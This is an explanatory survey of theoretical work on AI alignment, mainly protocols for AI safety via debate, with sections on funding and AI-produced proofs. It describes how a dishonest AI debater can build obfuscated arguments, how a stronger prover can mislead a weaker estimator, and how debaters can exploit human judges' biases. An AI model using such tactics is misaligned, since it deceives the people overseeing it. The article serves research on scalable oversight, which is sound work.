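The team was most excited about debate. Besides IP = PSPACE, it was thinking of the PCP theorem, which shows how to rewrite a proof so that a verifier can check it by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. This is attractive because the proof could be a million-page argument from an AI system and the verifier a person. But Aaronson's best-known result from his time at OpenAI was a watermark for text, which the company never deployed, partly because it feared losing customers.

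In his 2025 survey of the field, Aaronson says he still has no systematic answer to what theorists can do for alignment, so he offers a collection of problems instead. Some are about watermarks that survive translation, backdoors that a model cannot easily remove, and the no-coincidence conjecture. Another is to explain why models often do well on inputs unlike their training data, just as PAC learning explained success on inputs from the same source as the training data. He suggests that the explanation might involve sparsity, meaning that the rule depends on only a few features of the input.

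Eric Neyman of ARC contributed the newest problem in the survey, which turns a question about alignment into one in complexity theory. ARC wants to know how much easier a model would be to understand given its whole training history as well as its weights, and whether a short summary of that history would help as much. Training can be treated as an efficiently computable function f, where the input x records the training data and random choices, and f(x) is the finished model. If the model has n bits, x might have n² bits, so a million-bit model would have a trillion-bit history.

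Some properties of the model may be easy to compute from x but hard to compute from f(x) alone, even though f(x) determines them. Neyman asks whether x always has a *digest*, no longer than a fixed multiple of n, that is easy to compute and makes all of those properties easy to compute.

Aaronson's possible counterexample uses his one-way function. The "model" is the remainder when b^x is divided by N, the product of two large primes p and q. The properties of interest are the remainders of c^x for other bases c, which are easy to compute from x. The remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a short digest that works. If N is 35, for example, (p − 1)(q − 1) is 4 × 6 = 24, so x = 29 has the digest 5, and 2^29 and 2^5 both leave 32 when divided by 35. But nobody knows how to compute this digest, or any other that works, without factoring N.

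If the counterexample holds, a good summary of training can exist but be infeasible to find. It would not hold against a quantum computer, which could factor N. This function is also very unlike the training of a neural network, so the answer for realistic training could be different.

### Other money for theorists

Open Philanthropy gave the University of Texas at Austin $1.65 million over three years for Aaronson's research on AI safety and complexity theory, according to Good Ventures. It is unclear whether the grant came from the 2025 call. Aaronson wanted to build a group of students and postdocs and to run a "consulting shop" for anyone working on alignment who had a problem in theoretical computer science. One result is *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

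When Aaronson announced the grant, a reader objected that theorists were trying to look important by competing with practitioners, and asked why proofs would be more useful than what engineers do. Aaronson replied that theory had created the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was worth investigating whether theory could help here too. He expects theory to play a smaller role than experiment. The cryptography example is a good reason to fund some theorists, but funders can't use it to decide how many.

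ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 exploratory grants, separate from its main programme, with budgets of up to £500,000. Vanessa Kosoy has one for a mathematical theory of learning and alignment, and Francis Rhys Ward has one for formalising the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. None of the 15 titles mentions complexity theory or cryptography, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, which is on the subject, received ARIA funding.

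AI companies have mostly funded other work. The *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen through calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. OpenAI, however, included complexity theory among the subjects it hoped to support when it contributed to the Alignment Project. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outside researchers should do foundational work that is uncorrelated with the company's own, in case current methods do not scale as expected.

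### Whether funders moved from theory to experiment

Some evidence suggests that funders lost interest in theory between 2022 and 2026. OpenAI had recruited a theorist at the start of this period, and Schmidt Sciences said at the end of it that oversight needed experiments. In between, Open Philanthropy marked eight of its 21 areas as favourites, and only one of those was theoretical. Under its new name, it has since recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for experiments on controlling untrusted models.

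Open Philanthropy's 2021 call was entirely about deep learning systems, and it added theoretical areas only in 2025. ARIA also shifted money away from machine learning. It had set aside £18 million for fine-tuning machine learning models to use its mathematical tools, but ARIA's *Funded projects* records that it cancelled this part of the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis from May 2026, Nora Ammann explains that general AI systems had improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved the money into the tools. These include software as well as theory, but the theory strand survived with a broader aim.

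The largest grant also went to an organisation that emphasises theory. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). That is almost a hundred times the grant for Aaronson's group. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution will spend some of the money on experiments and on AI systems that help with research, so not all of it is for theory.

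Funding for safety research as a whole has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of more than $1 billion in 2026 for technical safety, security and field-building. These totals do not separate theory from experiment, so theory's share could have fallen even as funding grew.

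On this evidence, funders have not generally moved away from theory. Schmidt Sciences did ask for that shift within oversight research, and Open Philanthropy required theorists to check their claims on real networks. Aaronson's complaint that progress has been almost entirely empirical is about results, and it could be true even if funders are spending more on theory than before.

### What AI-produced proofs change

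In 2026 AI systems began to settle well-known open problems in mathematics. Resolution cites AI's refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It concludes that the time has come to automate alignment research, and expects people and AI systems to build up a body of theory together, similar to how programmers now work with coding agents. It does not plan to begin by running an AI system on a long list of problems, as in AI's successes on Erdős problems, because that approach needs a large set of well-defined problems.

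Resolution still sees a use for stated conjectures. Research on heuristic arguments keeps producing conjectures in complexity theory, and Resolution thinks people or methods from elsewhere in the field may be able to settle them. It also warns that AI systems make mistakes, which are hard to catch when the work depends on judging what is worth proving.

ARIA's plan also leaves judgement to people. Ammann argues that once AI finds the proofs and a program checks them, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine these most carefully. This gives mathematicians a reason to spend less time proving things about a model of an AI system and more time asking whether the model is right.

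Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the money 12 days after their first conversation.

People disagree about whether alignment has suitable problems for mathematicians. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 online discussion, a mathematician described colleagues who feared for their jobs and were leaving for AI companies. One participant suggested that someone organise the open problems in alignment into a form mathematicians could understand. Another replied that many were ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. Several people thought it more urgent to persuade mathematicians not to help AI companies build more powerful systems.

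In *Math for AI Safety* (2024), Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, asked what mathematicians could contribute. He said in the 2026 discussion that Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research agendas while he was writing a survey for mathematicians. He put the problems in a public repository, which he called very much a work in progress, and asked for suggestions.

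## Debate when the honest side has limited computing power

Suppose two AI systems debate a yes-or-no question before a judge who can do much less computation than either of them. A good protocol would let a debater with the right answer win against any opponent, and let an honest opponent defeat a debater with the wrong answer. This is difficult because real debaters also have limited computing power. The honest side should need only modestly more computation than the dishonest side, since otherwise a liar could win by forcing the honest side to do more computation than it can. The main theoretical question about debate is whether any protocol achieves this.

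### The original proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other in a zero-sum game. Two systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

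In one example, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last disputed point, rather than compare all the possible destinations. If both debaters chose their points well, the result is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

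To study how far debate could extend a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. Without help, this judge can solve only the problems that efficient algorithms can solve. If one AI system supplies an answer for it to check, it can solve problems in NP. If two systems debate for a polynomial number of turns and play perfectly, it can decide any problem in PSPACE (problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory).

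For example, suppose Alice says there are 24 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half, and her numbers have to add up to 24, so she says 15 up to 50 and 9 from 51 to 100. Bob knows that the second number should be 10 and asks her to split that half in the same way. After about seven rounds, Alice has to say that a particular prime, perhaps 97, is not prime, and the judge can check this herself.

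Bob wins because he knows the right count for every range. The best algorithm the 2018 paper cites for counting primes of up to n bits takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so an efficient Bob would not know the counts. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe the result as only an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

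"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a wrong digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. Both debaters could search through possible moves with full access to the judge, so the experiment did not test debaters who have trouble finding the right move.

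### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. They fixed several problems with the rules, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which a dishonest debater could often build.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, all of which must hold. Exactly one step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob may be certain that the conclusion is false, but he can only say that any particular step has a 99% chance of being right. If the judge examines one step, she will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. Halving the argument repeatedly doesn't help, because Bob has to guess which half contains the error. After about seven guesses he reaches a single step, and the chance that it contains the error is still 1 in 100.

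Now suppose Alice is honest and all 100 steps are right, but Bob insists that there must be an error somewhere. The judge sees almost the same debate. If she trusts such arguments, she will accept some false conclusions, and if she rejects them, honest debaters will lose when defending true ones. She could check all 100 steps, but checking millions would take too much work. Barnes and Christiano point out that if she could check every step, the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments and let a checker go through them.

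Both debaters can know that an error exists without being able to find it. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal the factors 7 and 13. Similar tests are quick for a number with hundreds of digits, but finding its factors may be infeasible. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number has no factors below some value X and none above it. An honest opponent who always knew which claim to attack could use that to find a factor.

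Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They were more worried by their ability to build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. To build one, a debater chooses a subclaim that would support the answer and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, argues that it is true, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer.

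Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. In one partly expanded honest argument, the largest disagreement over a final subclaim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of claims with a proof of manageable length that an efficient checker, who may toss coins, can verify. MA is far smaller than PSPACE and excludes many things an expert knows from experience but could not prove to a layperson step by step.

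### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows that an honest debater with limited computing power can win if someone can write out the whole argument. The paper treats human judgement as an oracle and the task as a computation of T steps, some of which query the oracle. For example, reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn requires judging whether each study has a clear methodological flaw.

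Debate in which the honest side has limited computing power needs two competing debaters, because the single-prover theorems that attracted OpenAI's alignment team, IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem, can fail when a computation includes questions to an oracle, which here is human judgement. Their proofs depend on rewriting the computation as algebra, and nobody can do that for human judgement.

In the simplest protocol, Alice writes down the result of each of the T steps. Bob goes through the computation and points to a step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if it requires human judgement. Alice cannot hide an error because Bob can do every step himself.

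The theorem covers any problem that a machine can decide in T steps with questions of length l to an oracle, which stands for human judgment. The honest debater needs O(T log T) steps, and the judge needs O(l log T) steps and O(1) oracle questions, where O leaves out constant factors. The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If T grows from a thousand to a million, the honest debater does about two thousand times as much work, but the number of questions people must answer stays the same.

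This version allows cross-examination, in which participants can question separate copies of a debater that have not seen the rest of the debate. The result also covers tasks where Alice must propose a solution, as long as someone could check it and its justification in T steps.

People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also studied an oracle that gives random answers. Alice might claim there is a 75% chance that a person would call a study clearly flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many people. Small errors in such probabilities can accumulate over a long computation, so the theorem requires that if no answer's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times that amount. The judge then needs to ask O(K²) questions, and the right side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate can increase this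 rate.

Irving and others checked a version of this result in Lean. The number of questions is constant but large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge would need about 20 million answers about the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues presumably chose these constants to make the proof simple, and a practical version could use far fewer answers.

The more serious limitation is that the honest debater must produce or check an argument that a person could follow in full. An AI system might use learned shortcuts to answer a question in 1,000 steps when an argument that a person could follow would take 1,000^5, or a million billion. The theorem still applies, because the longer argument is polynomial in the number of steps the AI took, but no debater could write it out. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can work when no argument of manageable length can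 be checked by a person.

A later result suggests that the judge's time is not the main obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge must read. For a circuit of a million gates, Alice can write down the output of every gate and Bob can point to a mistake. The judge then reads about 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check it. More generally, a judge who reads O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the input, can settle any problem in PSPACE. The result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not help an honest debater who cannot find the mistake.

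### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the honest opponent has to do. In earlier recursive debates, Bob had to choose which of Alice's subclaims to attack. Here he only has to give probabilities, and Alice has to show that they are wrong. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. A debate has the following steps:

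1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. It can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. A trusted random process uses Bob's probabilities to draw an answer to each subclaim, and a fixed rule combines these answers into an answer to the current claim. Comparing this with Bob's earlier probability shows whether his estimates are consistent.
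5. Alice chooses a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong, and it becomes the current claim. They repeat steps 2 to 5 until the subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge.
6. Alice says whether Bob's probability for this last subclaim is too low, too high or about right, and a person gives the answer.

After each comparison, Alice receives w × s × (v − p), and Bob loses the same amount. Here p is Bob's probability, and v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. The sign s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The weight w increases at each level, so catching Bob in an error late in the debate makes up for earlier losses. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a yes or no, randomly drawn using Bob's first probability, matches her answer.

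An honest Alice can rely on this game only if her argument is stable. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the subclaims' probabilities by less than ε always changes the claim's probability by less than ρ × ε. The weights grow by a factor of 1/r at each level, where r = ε(1 − ρ)/4.

### An example with numbers

Take ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, so that r is 1/40. Alice wants to show that a new payroll program works. She offers five independent pieces of evidence, and her claim holds if at least three of them do. Suppose all five hold, but Bob gives each one a probability just above 80%. The claim then has a probability of about 94%. Errors of 20 percentage points in the evidence have changed the claim's probability by only 6 points, which is within the limit of 10, so the argument is stable. If the claim needed all five to hold, its probability would fall to 33%,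 and the argument would not be stable.

A debate with two levels has a main claim and subclaims that people can judge. The reward for the first answer is set to 1 point to avoid tiny fractions. The consistency check then has a weight of 40, and the final human judgement has a weight of 1,600. The table gives Alice's average points when she argues that the main claim is true.

| Situation | First answer | Consistency check | Human judgement | Total |
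|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, five pieces of evidence; Bob says 100% throughout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same claim; Bob says 32%, then 100% for each piece | 0.32 | 27.2 | 0 | 27.5 |
| The same claim; Bob says 32%, then 40% for each piece | 0.32 | about 0 | 960 | about 960 |
| False claim, 100 necessary steps with one hidden error; Bob says 37%, then 99% for each step | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
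| True claim, 10,000 necessary steps; Bob says 37%, then 99.99% for each step | 0.37 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

Bob does best by telling the truth from the start. If he lies about the main claim and then tells the truth about the evidence (second row), Alice collects 40 × (1 − 0.32). If he keeps his story consistent by lying about the evidence too (third row), Alice picks any piece of evidence, says that 40% is too low, and collects 1,600 × (1 − 0.40) when a person confirms it.

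The fourth row is the obfuscated argument. Bob can't find the error, but he doesn't need to, because his estimates are consistent. If each of the 100 steps had an independent 99% chance of being true, they would all hold about 37% of the time. Alice can't find the error either. As far as she can tell, each step is true 99% of the time, so on average she gains nothing by saying that 99% is too high or too low. If she had a stable argument for the right answer, she could have scored at least 0.8 points by giving it.

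The last row shows why completeness requires stability. Alice knows that every step is true, but Bob can make the conclusion look doubtful with an error of only a hundredth of a percentage point on each step. She earns less than the 0.8 points that a stable argument would guarantee, and Bob does better by lying than by conceding a full point.

### What the theorems guarantee

Under the completeness theorem, an honest Alice earns at least (1 − ε)/n on nearly all questions, where n is the length of the question in bits, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. The theorem assumes that Alice's argument is stable and that she can answer every subclaim correctly. If Bob starts by lying, he must either switch to telling the truth at some point or contradict the human judge at the end. Stability ensures that Alice can profit in either case.

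The soundness theorem guarantees that for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob can hold her average payoff to at most a/n + η, where a is the fraction of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that can be made small by giving Bob more computation. The theorem does not require stability or assume that Alice knows the answers to her subclaims, so an obfuscated argument does not break the guarantee.

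The proof finds probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth. Bob starts with uniform guesses. Whenever a test that uses Alice's abilities can tell his guesses from the true answers, the proof adjusts the guesses to defeat that test. Each adjustment makes measurable progress, so a limited number is enough. This shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists. Nobody could construct him this way in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers, so training would have to find one.

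Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two theorems for a game in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds as well as he can. If Alice's strategy is close to the best available to her, she answers more than 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly. That is 96% for ε = 0.01 but only 20% for the example's ε = 0.2, so a useful guarantee needs a much smaller ε. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so it does not ensure that the judge will get any particular one right.

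The protocol requires a lot of computing power. If each split produces q subclaims and the debate has d levels, the bound on Bob's size is O(q × 2^(2q) × n × d²/η²), which the UK institute has asked theorists to improve. The difference between honest and dishonest payoffs is only about 1/n, so η has to be smaller than that, and the bound then grows a little faster than n³. Writing out the full argument takes n^c steps for some constant c, so according to this bound, the protocol saves work only if c is greater than 3.

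The factor of 2^(2q) is worse. The theorem counts q as a constant because q does not depend on n, but q is on the order of c × (8/ε)^c. When ε = 0.01 and c = 4, this factor has about a trillion digits. This is an upper bound, and a trained estimator might need far less computation. But the theorem alone does not guarantee that an estimator could keep up in debates of a realistic size.

### Do real arguments have the stability it needs?

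Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural requirement, because an argument is unreliable if tiny changes in the probability of one subclaim can change its conclusion. Scientists who combine many studies often run a similar check by leaving one study out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that stable arguments exist when every human judgement in the original argument has enough independent evidence behind it. The proof replaces each judgement with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence, much as in the payroll example. But the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. If the pieces share a mistake, the vote can give a wrong answer with high confidence, so the method needs independence to be safe as well as useful.

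Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the protocol by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). She praised the technical work but said it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. As she understood the definition, it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that requires every step to be correct. She also said the protocol does not solve the examples in her original 2020 post.

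Irving's colleague Jacob Pfau asked Barnes whether she had already known that obfuscation was a problem only for completeness. She replied that she had always seen it that way. A judge could already get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that look similar.

This objection seems right. In the example above, the protocol removes the incentive to make the false argument, but it can also remove the incentive to make a long honest one. Still, the protocol is much better than ignoring every suspicious argument, because it gives a precise condition under which an honest debater wins without writing everything out. It makes progress on debate with limited computing power but doesn't solve the problem.

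Barnes suggested two ways to make further progress. Researchers might find that obfuscated arguments are rare, perhaps because they are harder to construct than she had thought or because honest debaters can usually find a stable alternative. Or they might design a protocol for identifying cases where the debaters would know where to look for an error. For example, mathematical understanding lets debaters quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right in a proof that a primality test works, but it does not help them factor a large number.

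Brown-Cohen and Irving write in their post that they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving agreed with Barnes that experiments are needed and said that follow-up studies had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Pfau suggested showing debaters a textbook proof and asking them whether it uses a particular theorem, while the judge sees only their arguments. The debaters would have to argue about what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence on that question.

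Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes they have similar abilities, as they would if they were copies of one model. If Alice were much stronger, he said, she could make arguments that Bob could not defend against. A developer who used an old, trusted model as the estimator for a much more capable new one therefore could not rely on the theorem.

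### Would training find honest play?

The theorems describe what happens when both debaters play well, but they do not show that training will make them do so. Irving and colleagues raised this problem in 2018. Two models might learn to be honest, forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a model that starts lying again. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents such cycles, but Irving and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to.

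The 2025 paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from Alice's average payoff, since a dishonest Alice's payoff should fall below a known threshold. This test works only if Bob is playing nearly as well as he can, because Alice could also get a high payoff by lying to a poorly trained Bob.

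The size of the payoffs also affects how many debates training needs. If Bob attacked subclaims at random in an ordinary recursive debate about a question of n bits, he could need n^c debates to catch one flaw. Prover-estimator debate needs about n debates to give training a useful signal. This is a large improvement in theory, but a question of 10,000 bits would still require about 10,000 debates.

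In *When Debate Fails*, an early attempt to train the protocol, Guan and Hou (2026) had language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters debate multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger language models stood in for the human judge. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover barely changed from its starting model. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and say their results do not refute the theory.

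The experiment is weak evidence even about training. The models were very small by 2026 standards, and in a sample debate the prover's subclaims were barely relevant to the claim they were supposed to support. The researchers also trained the estimator to match the judge's answers rather than to maximise its payoff. They kept the debates shallow and did not test obfuscated arguments, so the results cannot show whether the protocol would handle them.

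## Human error, dependent evidence and honesty in debate

The first version of the theorem on prover-estimator debate contained an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a corrected version in July 2026 with three new co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who had found and fixed the error. By then the UK AI Security Institute had posed a long list of follow-up questions to theorists. Researchers have made the most progress on the technical questions, largely because those three also designed a different protocol with Brown-Cohen.

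### What the correction changed

The error was in the definition of stability, which limited how far Bob, the estimator, could be wrong about each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. The corrected definition limits only how far he can be wrong about each subclaim overall, so his doubts about different subclaims can be correlated.

In the payroll example, Alice has five true pieces of evidence, and her claim holds if at least three of them do. Bob gives each piece an 80% chance of holding. If he treats them as independent, the claim has a 94% chance of holding. Suppose he instead believes there is a one-in-three chance that three randomly chosen pieces fail together, and that otherwise all five hold. Each piece still has an 80% chance, but the claim's chance falls to 67%. The same 20-point error on each piece of evidence therefore causes a 33-point error on the claim instead of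 a 6-point one.

Under the corrected definition, an argument is ρ-stable if errors of up to ε in the subclaims' probabilities never change the conclusion's probability by more than ρ × ε. In this example, ρ is 5/3. If the claim needed all five pieces, ρ would be 5, and a chain of 100 necessary steps would have a ρ of 100. Alice's guaranteed payoff shrinks by a factor of ρ at each level of the debate, so long chains remain impractical.

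The UK AI Security Institute had asked whether the original definition was the right one. There is a stronger case for the new one, because it is equivalent to a bound on *fractional block sensitivity*, which complexity theorists already used to study how many queries a randomised checker needs. A block is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if all of them flipped. Each block is given a weight, and the blocks containing any one answer can weigh at most 1 in total. The sensitivity is the largest possible sum of all the weights. The payroll argument has ten blocks of three pieces, and each piece is in six blocks. Weights of 1/6 therefore give a sensitivity of 10/6, or 5/3.

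### Replacing the estimator

The institute had also asked theorists to improve the bound on Bob's size, but the correction made it worse. The bound's factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split, became 2^(3q) because Bob now writes out a probability for every combination of answers. With ten subclaims, this makes the bound about a thousand times larger. Nobody has shown that a factor of this size is necessary.

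Another question concerned the proof that a suitable Bob exists, which relies on true answers that can take exponential time to find. The UK AI Security Institute suspects this is unavoidable. It asked for a proof or a counterexample, and for natural assumptions under which polynomial time would be enough. Nobody could run the algorithm that Brown-Cohen and colleagues still use in the corrected proof, and the question remains open.

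*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) gets around both problems by giving Bob an explicit procedure. Each round works as follows:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true. A rule that everyone accepted in advance must turn these answers into her original claim.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
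3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

Suppose Alice says a statistical assumption is justified because 66 of the 99 papers on the subject support it, and the agreed rule is to follow the majority. If most of the papers actually don't support it, then neither do at least 17 of her 66, and Bob has a better than one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single error would overturn her majority, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 1 in 50. With a limit of ρ = 4, she would lose for making such a fragile argument even if 50 papers did support the assumption, so an honest Alice with a narrow majority has to argue another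 way.

If Alice's first answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 rounds, this lower bound is 1 in 64, so about 300 debates would catch her with 99% probability. Checking every subclaim in the full tree would take 99³ human judgements, or nearly a million.

Bob only has to understand how Alice's argument fits together, not which of her answers are wrong. This answers another of the institute's questions, whether a protocol could work without giving the estimator more computing power than the prover. It also means that Alice no longer has to estimate probabilities accurately to know where to attack, although she must still be able to answer every subclaim correctly. In theory the protocol works even when Alice is far more capable than Bob, a case in which prover-estimator debate offers no guarantee. But people must still be able to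 tell whether the subclaims, if true, would settle the claim, and a much more capable Alice might split a claim in a way that looks valid to them but isn't.

The guarantee also covers every individual question, whereas the 2025 theorem covered only an average over questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary, but the October result shows that it is not. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that this should make training more stable, but it reports no training experiments.

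### A limit on what debate can do

The October paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as an oracle. If an argument has d levels, every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and every final question is different, then a checker who is right at least 90% of the time must consult the oracle at least 0.8 × ρ^d times. This bound counts the questions asked by Bob and the judge together. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the judge's share to one question, but only because the debaters go through the whole tree.

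This gives Barnes's objection to prover-estimator debate a mathematical form. When every step of an argument must hold, ρ equals q, so the bound is close to the total number of final questions and little can be saved. Theorists would have to assume something about how human judgement works to get past this limit. The methods behind IP = PSPACE are unlikely to work for people, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* leaves open whether some weaker assumption would help.

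Most real arguments have at least one fragile point. For example, a debater might restate a vague question precisely and then offer plenty of evidence for the restated version. If the restatement is wrong, the evidence is useless. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the 2025 theorems treat such points as known to everyone, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It expects accidental mistakes at these points to do less harm than deliberate ones. It asks for a theorem that uses this difference to weaken the stability requirement, but nobody seems to have published one.

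### Counterarguments and cross-examination

In the original debate proposal, either side could raise a new consideration, as Bob did with the expedited passport. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can only give probabilities, and in the October protocol he can only object that an argument is too sensitive or pick a subclaim. If Alice lists five favourable studies of her payroll program and leaves out a sixth that found serious errors, Bob has no way to bring up the sixth. The judge has to notice that five favourable studies do not settle the matter.

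The institute asks for a protocol that brings back counterarguments, and ideally cross-examination, while avoiding obfuscated arguments. It suggests borrowing from the theory of proofs with several provers. No such protocol had appeared by December 2026, and the corrected paper from Brown-Cohen and colleagues still lists the exchange of argument and counterargument among the features its protocol lacks. However, one proposal for dealing with the judge's mistakes does use cross-examination.

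### Errors that a debater can look for

All of these theorems assume that the human answer to a final question is correct. Asking several people helps if their mistakes are random, but not if they share a bias. A debater who trains against human judges will learn which questions they get wrong. The UK AI Security Institute asks whether the estimator could block questions that exploit such biases.

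In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes assuming that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming anything about which ones. Bob may then choose up to a fraction ε of all possible questions and rewrite the human answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors. Irving is less sure what happens when their computing power is limited, because Bob could then use only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently.

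The assumption depends on which questions the fraction ε refers to. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, or 10,000 out of a million. A debater who needs 50 judgements could take all 50 from those 10,000. Developers can observe the questions that trained debaters ask, so they could measure ε on those instead. But those questions may be very strange, and there is little reason to expect people to be right about 99% of them.

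Before the debate starts, Bob also has to decide which questions to mark, but the full list would be far too long to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff. Whenever a question comes up, the judge asks Cliff whether to reject it, then resets him so that he can't adapt to the debate. Testing Cliff on random questions shows whether he rejects too many. This method keeps Bob consistent, but Cliff must have worked out a strategy for the whole debate in advance, which could be very hard. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually as the debate proceeds, but does not know how to do this when different branches of the debate lead to the same question.

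A commenter, Wei Dai, asked how to measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare people's answers with. Irving replied that in some cases larger teams with more time and expertise could supply better answers. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". This second method finds roughly the largest ε at which the system still makes progress, and people's actual error rate could be higher.

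Dai also offered a pessimistic analogy. Suppose the judge is an oracle that knows which computer programs eventually stop, instead of a human, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can rewrite all of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her answer without help. If human questions are similar, the rule could block most useful arguments about specialised subjects.

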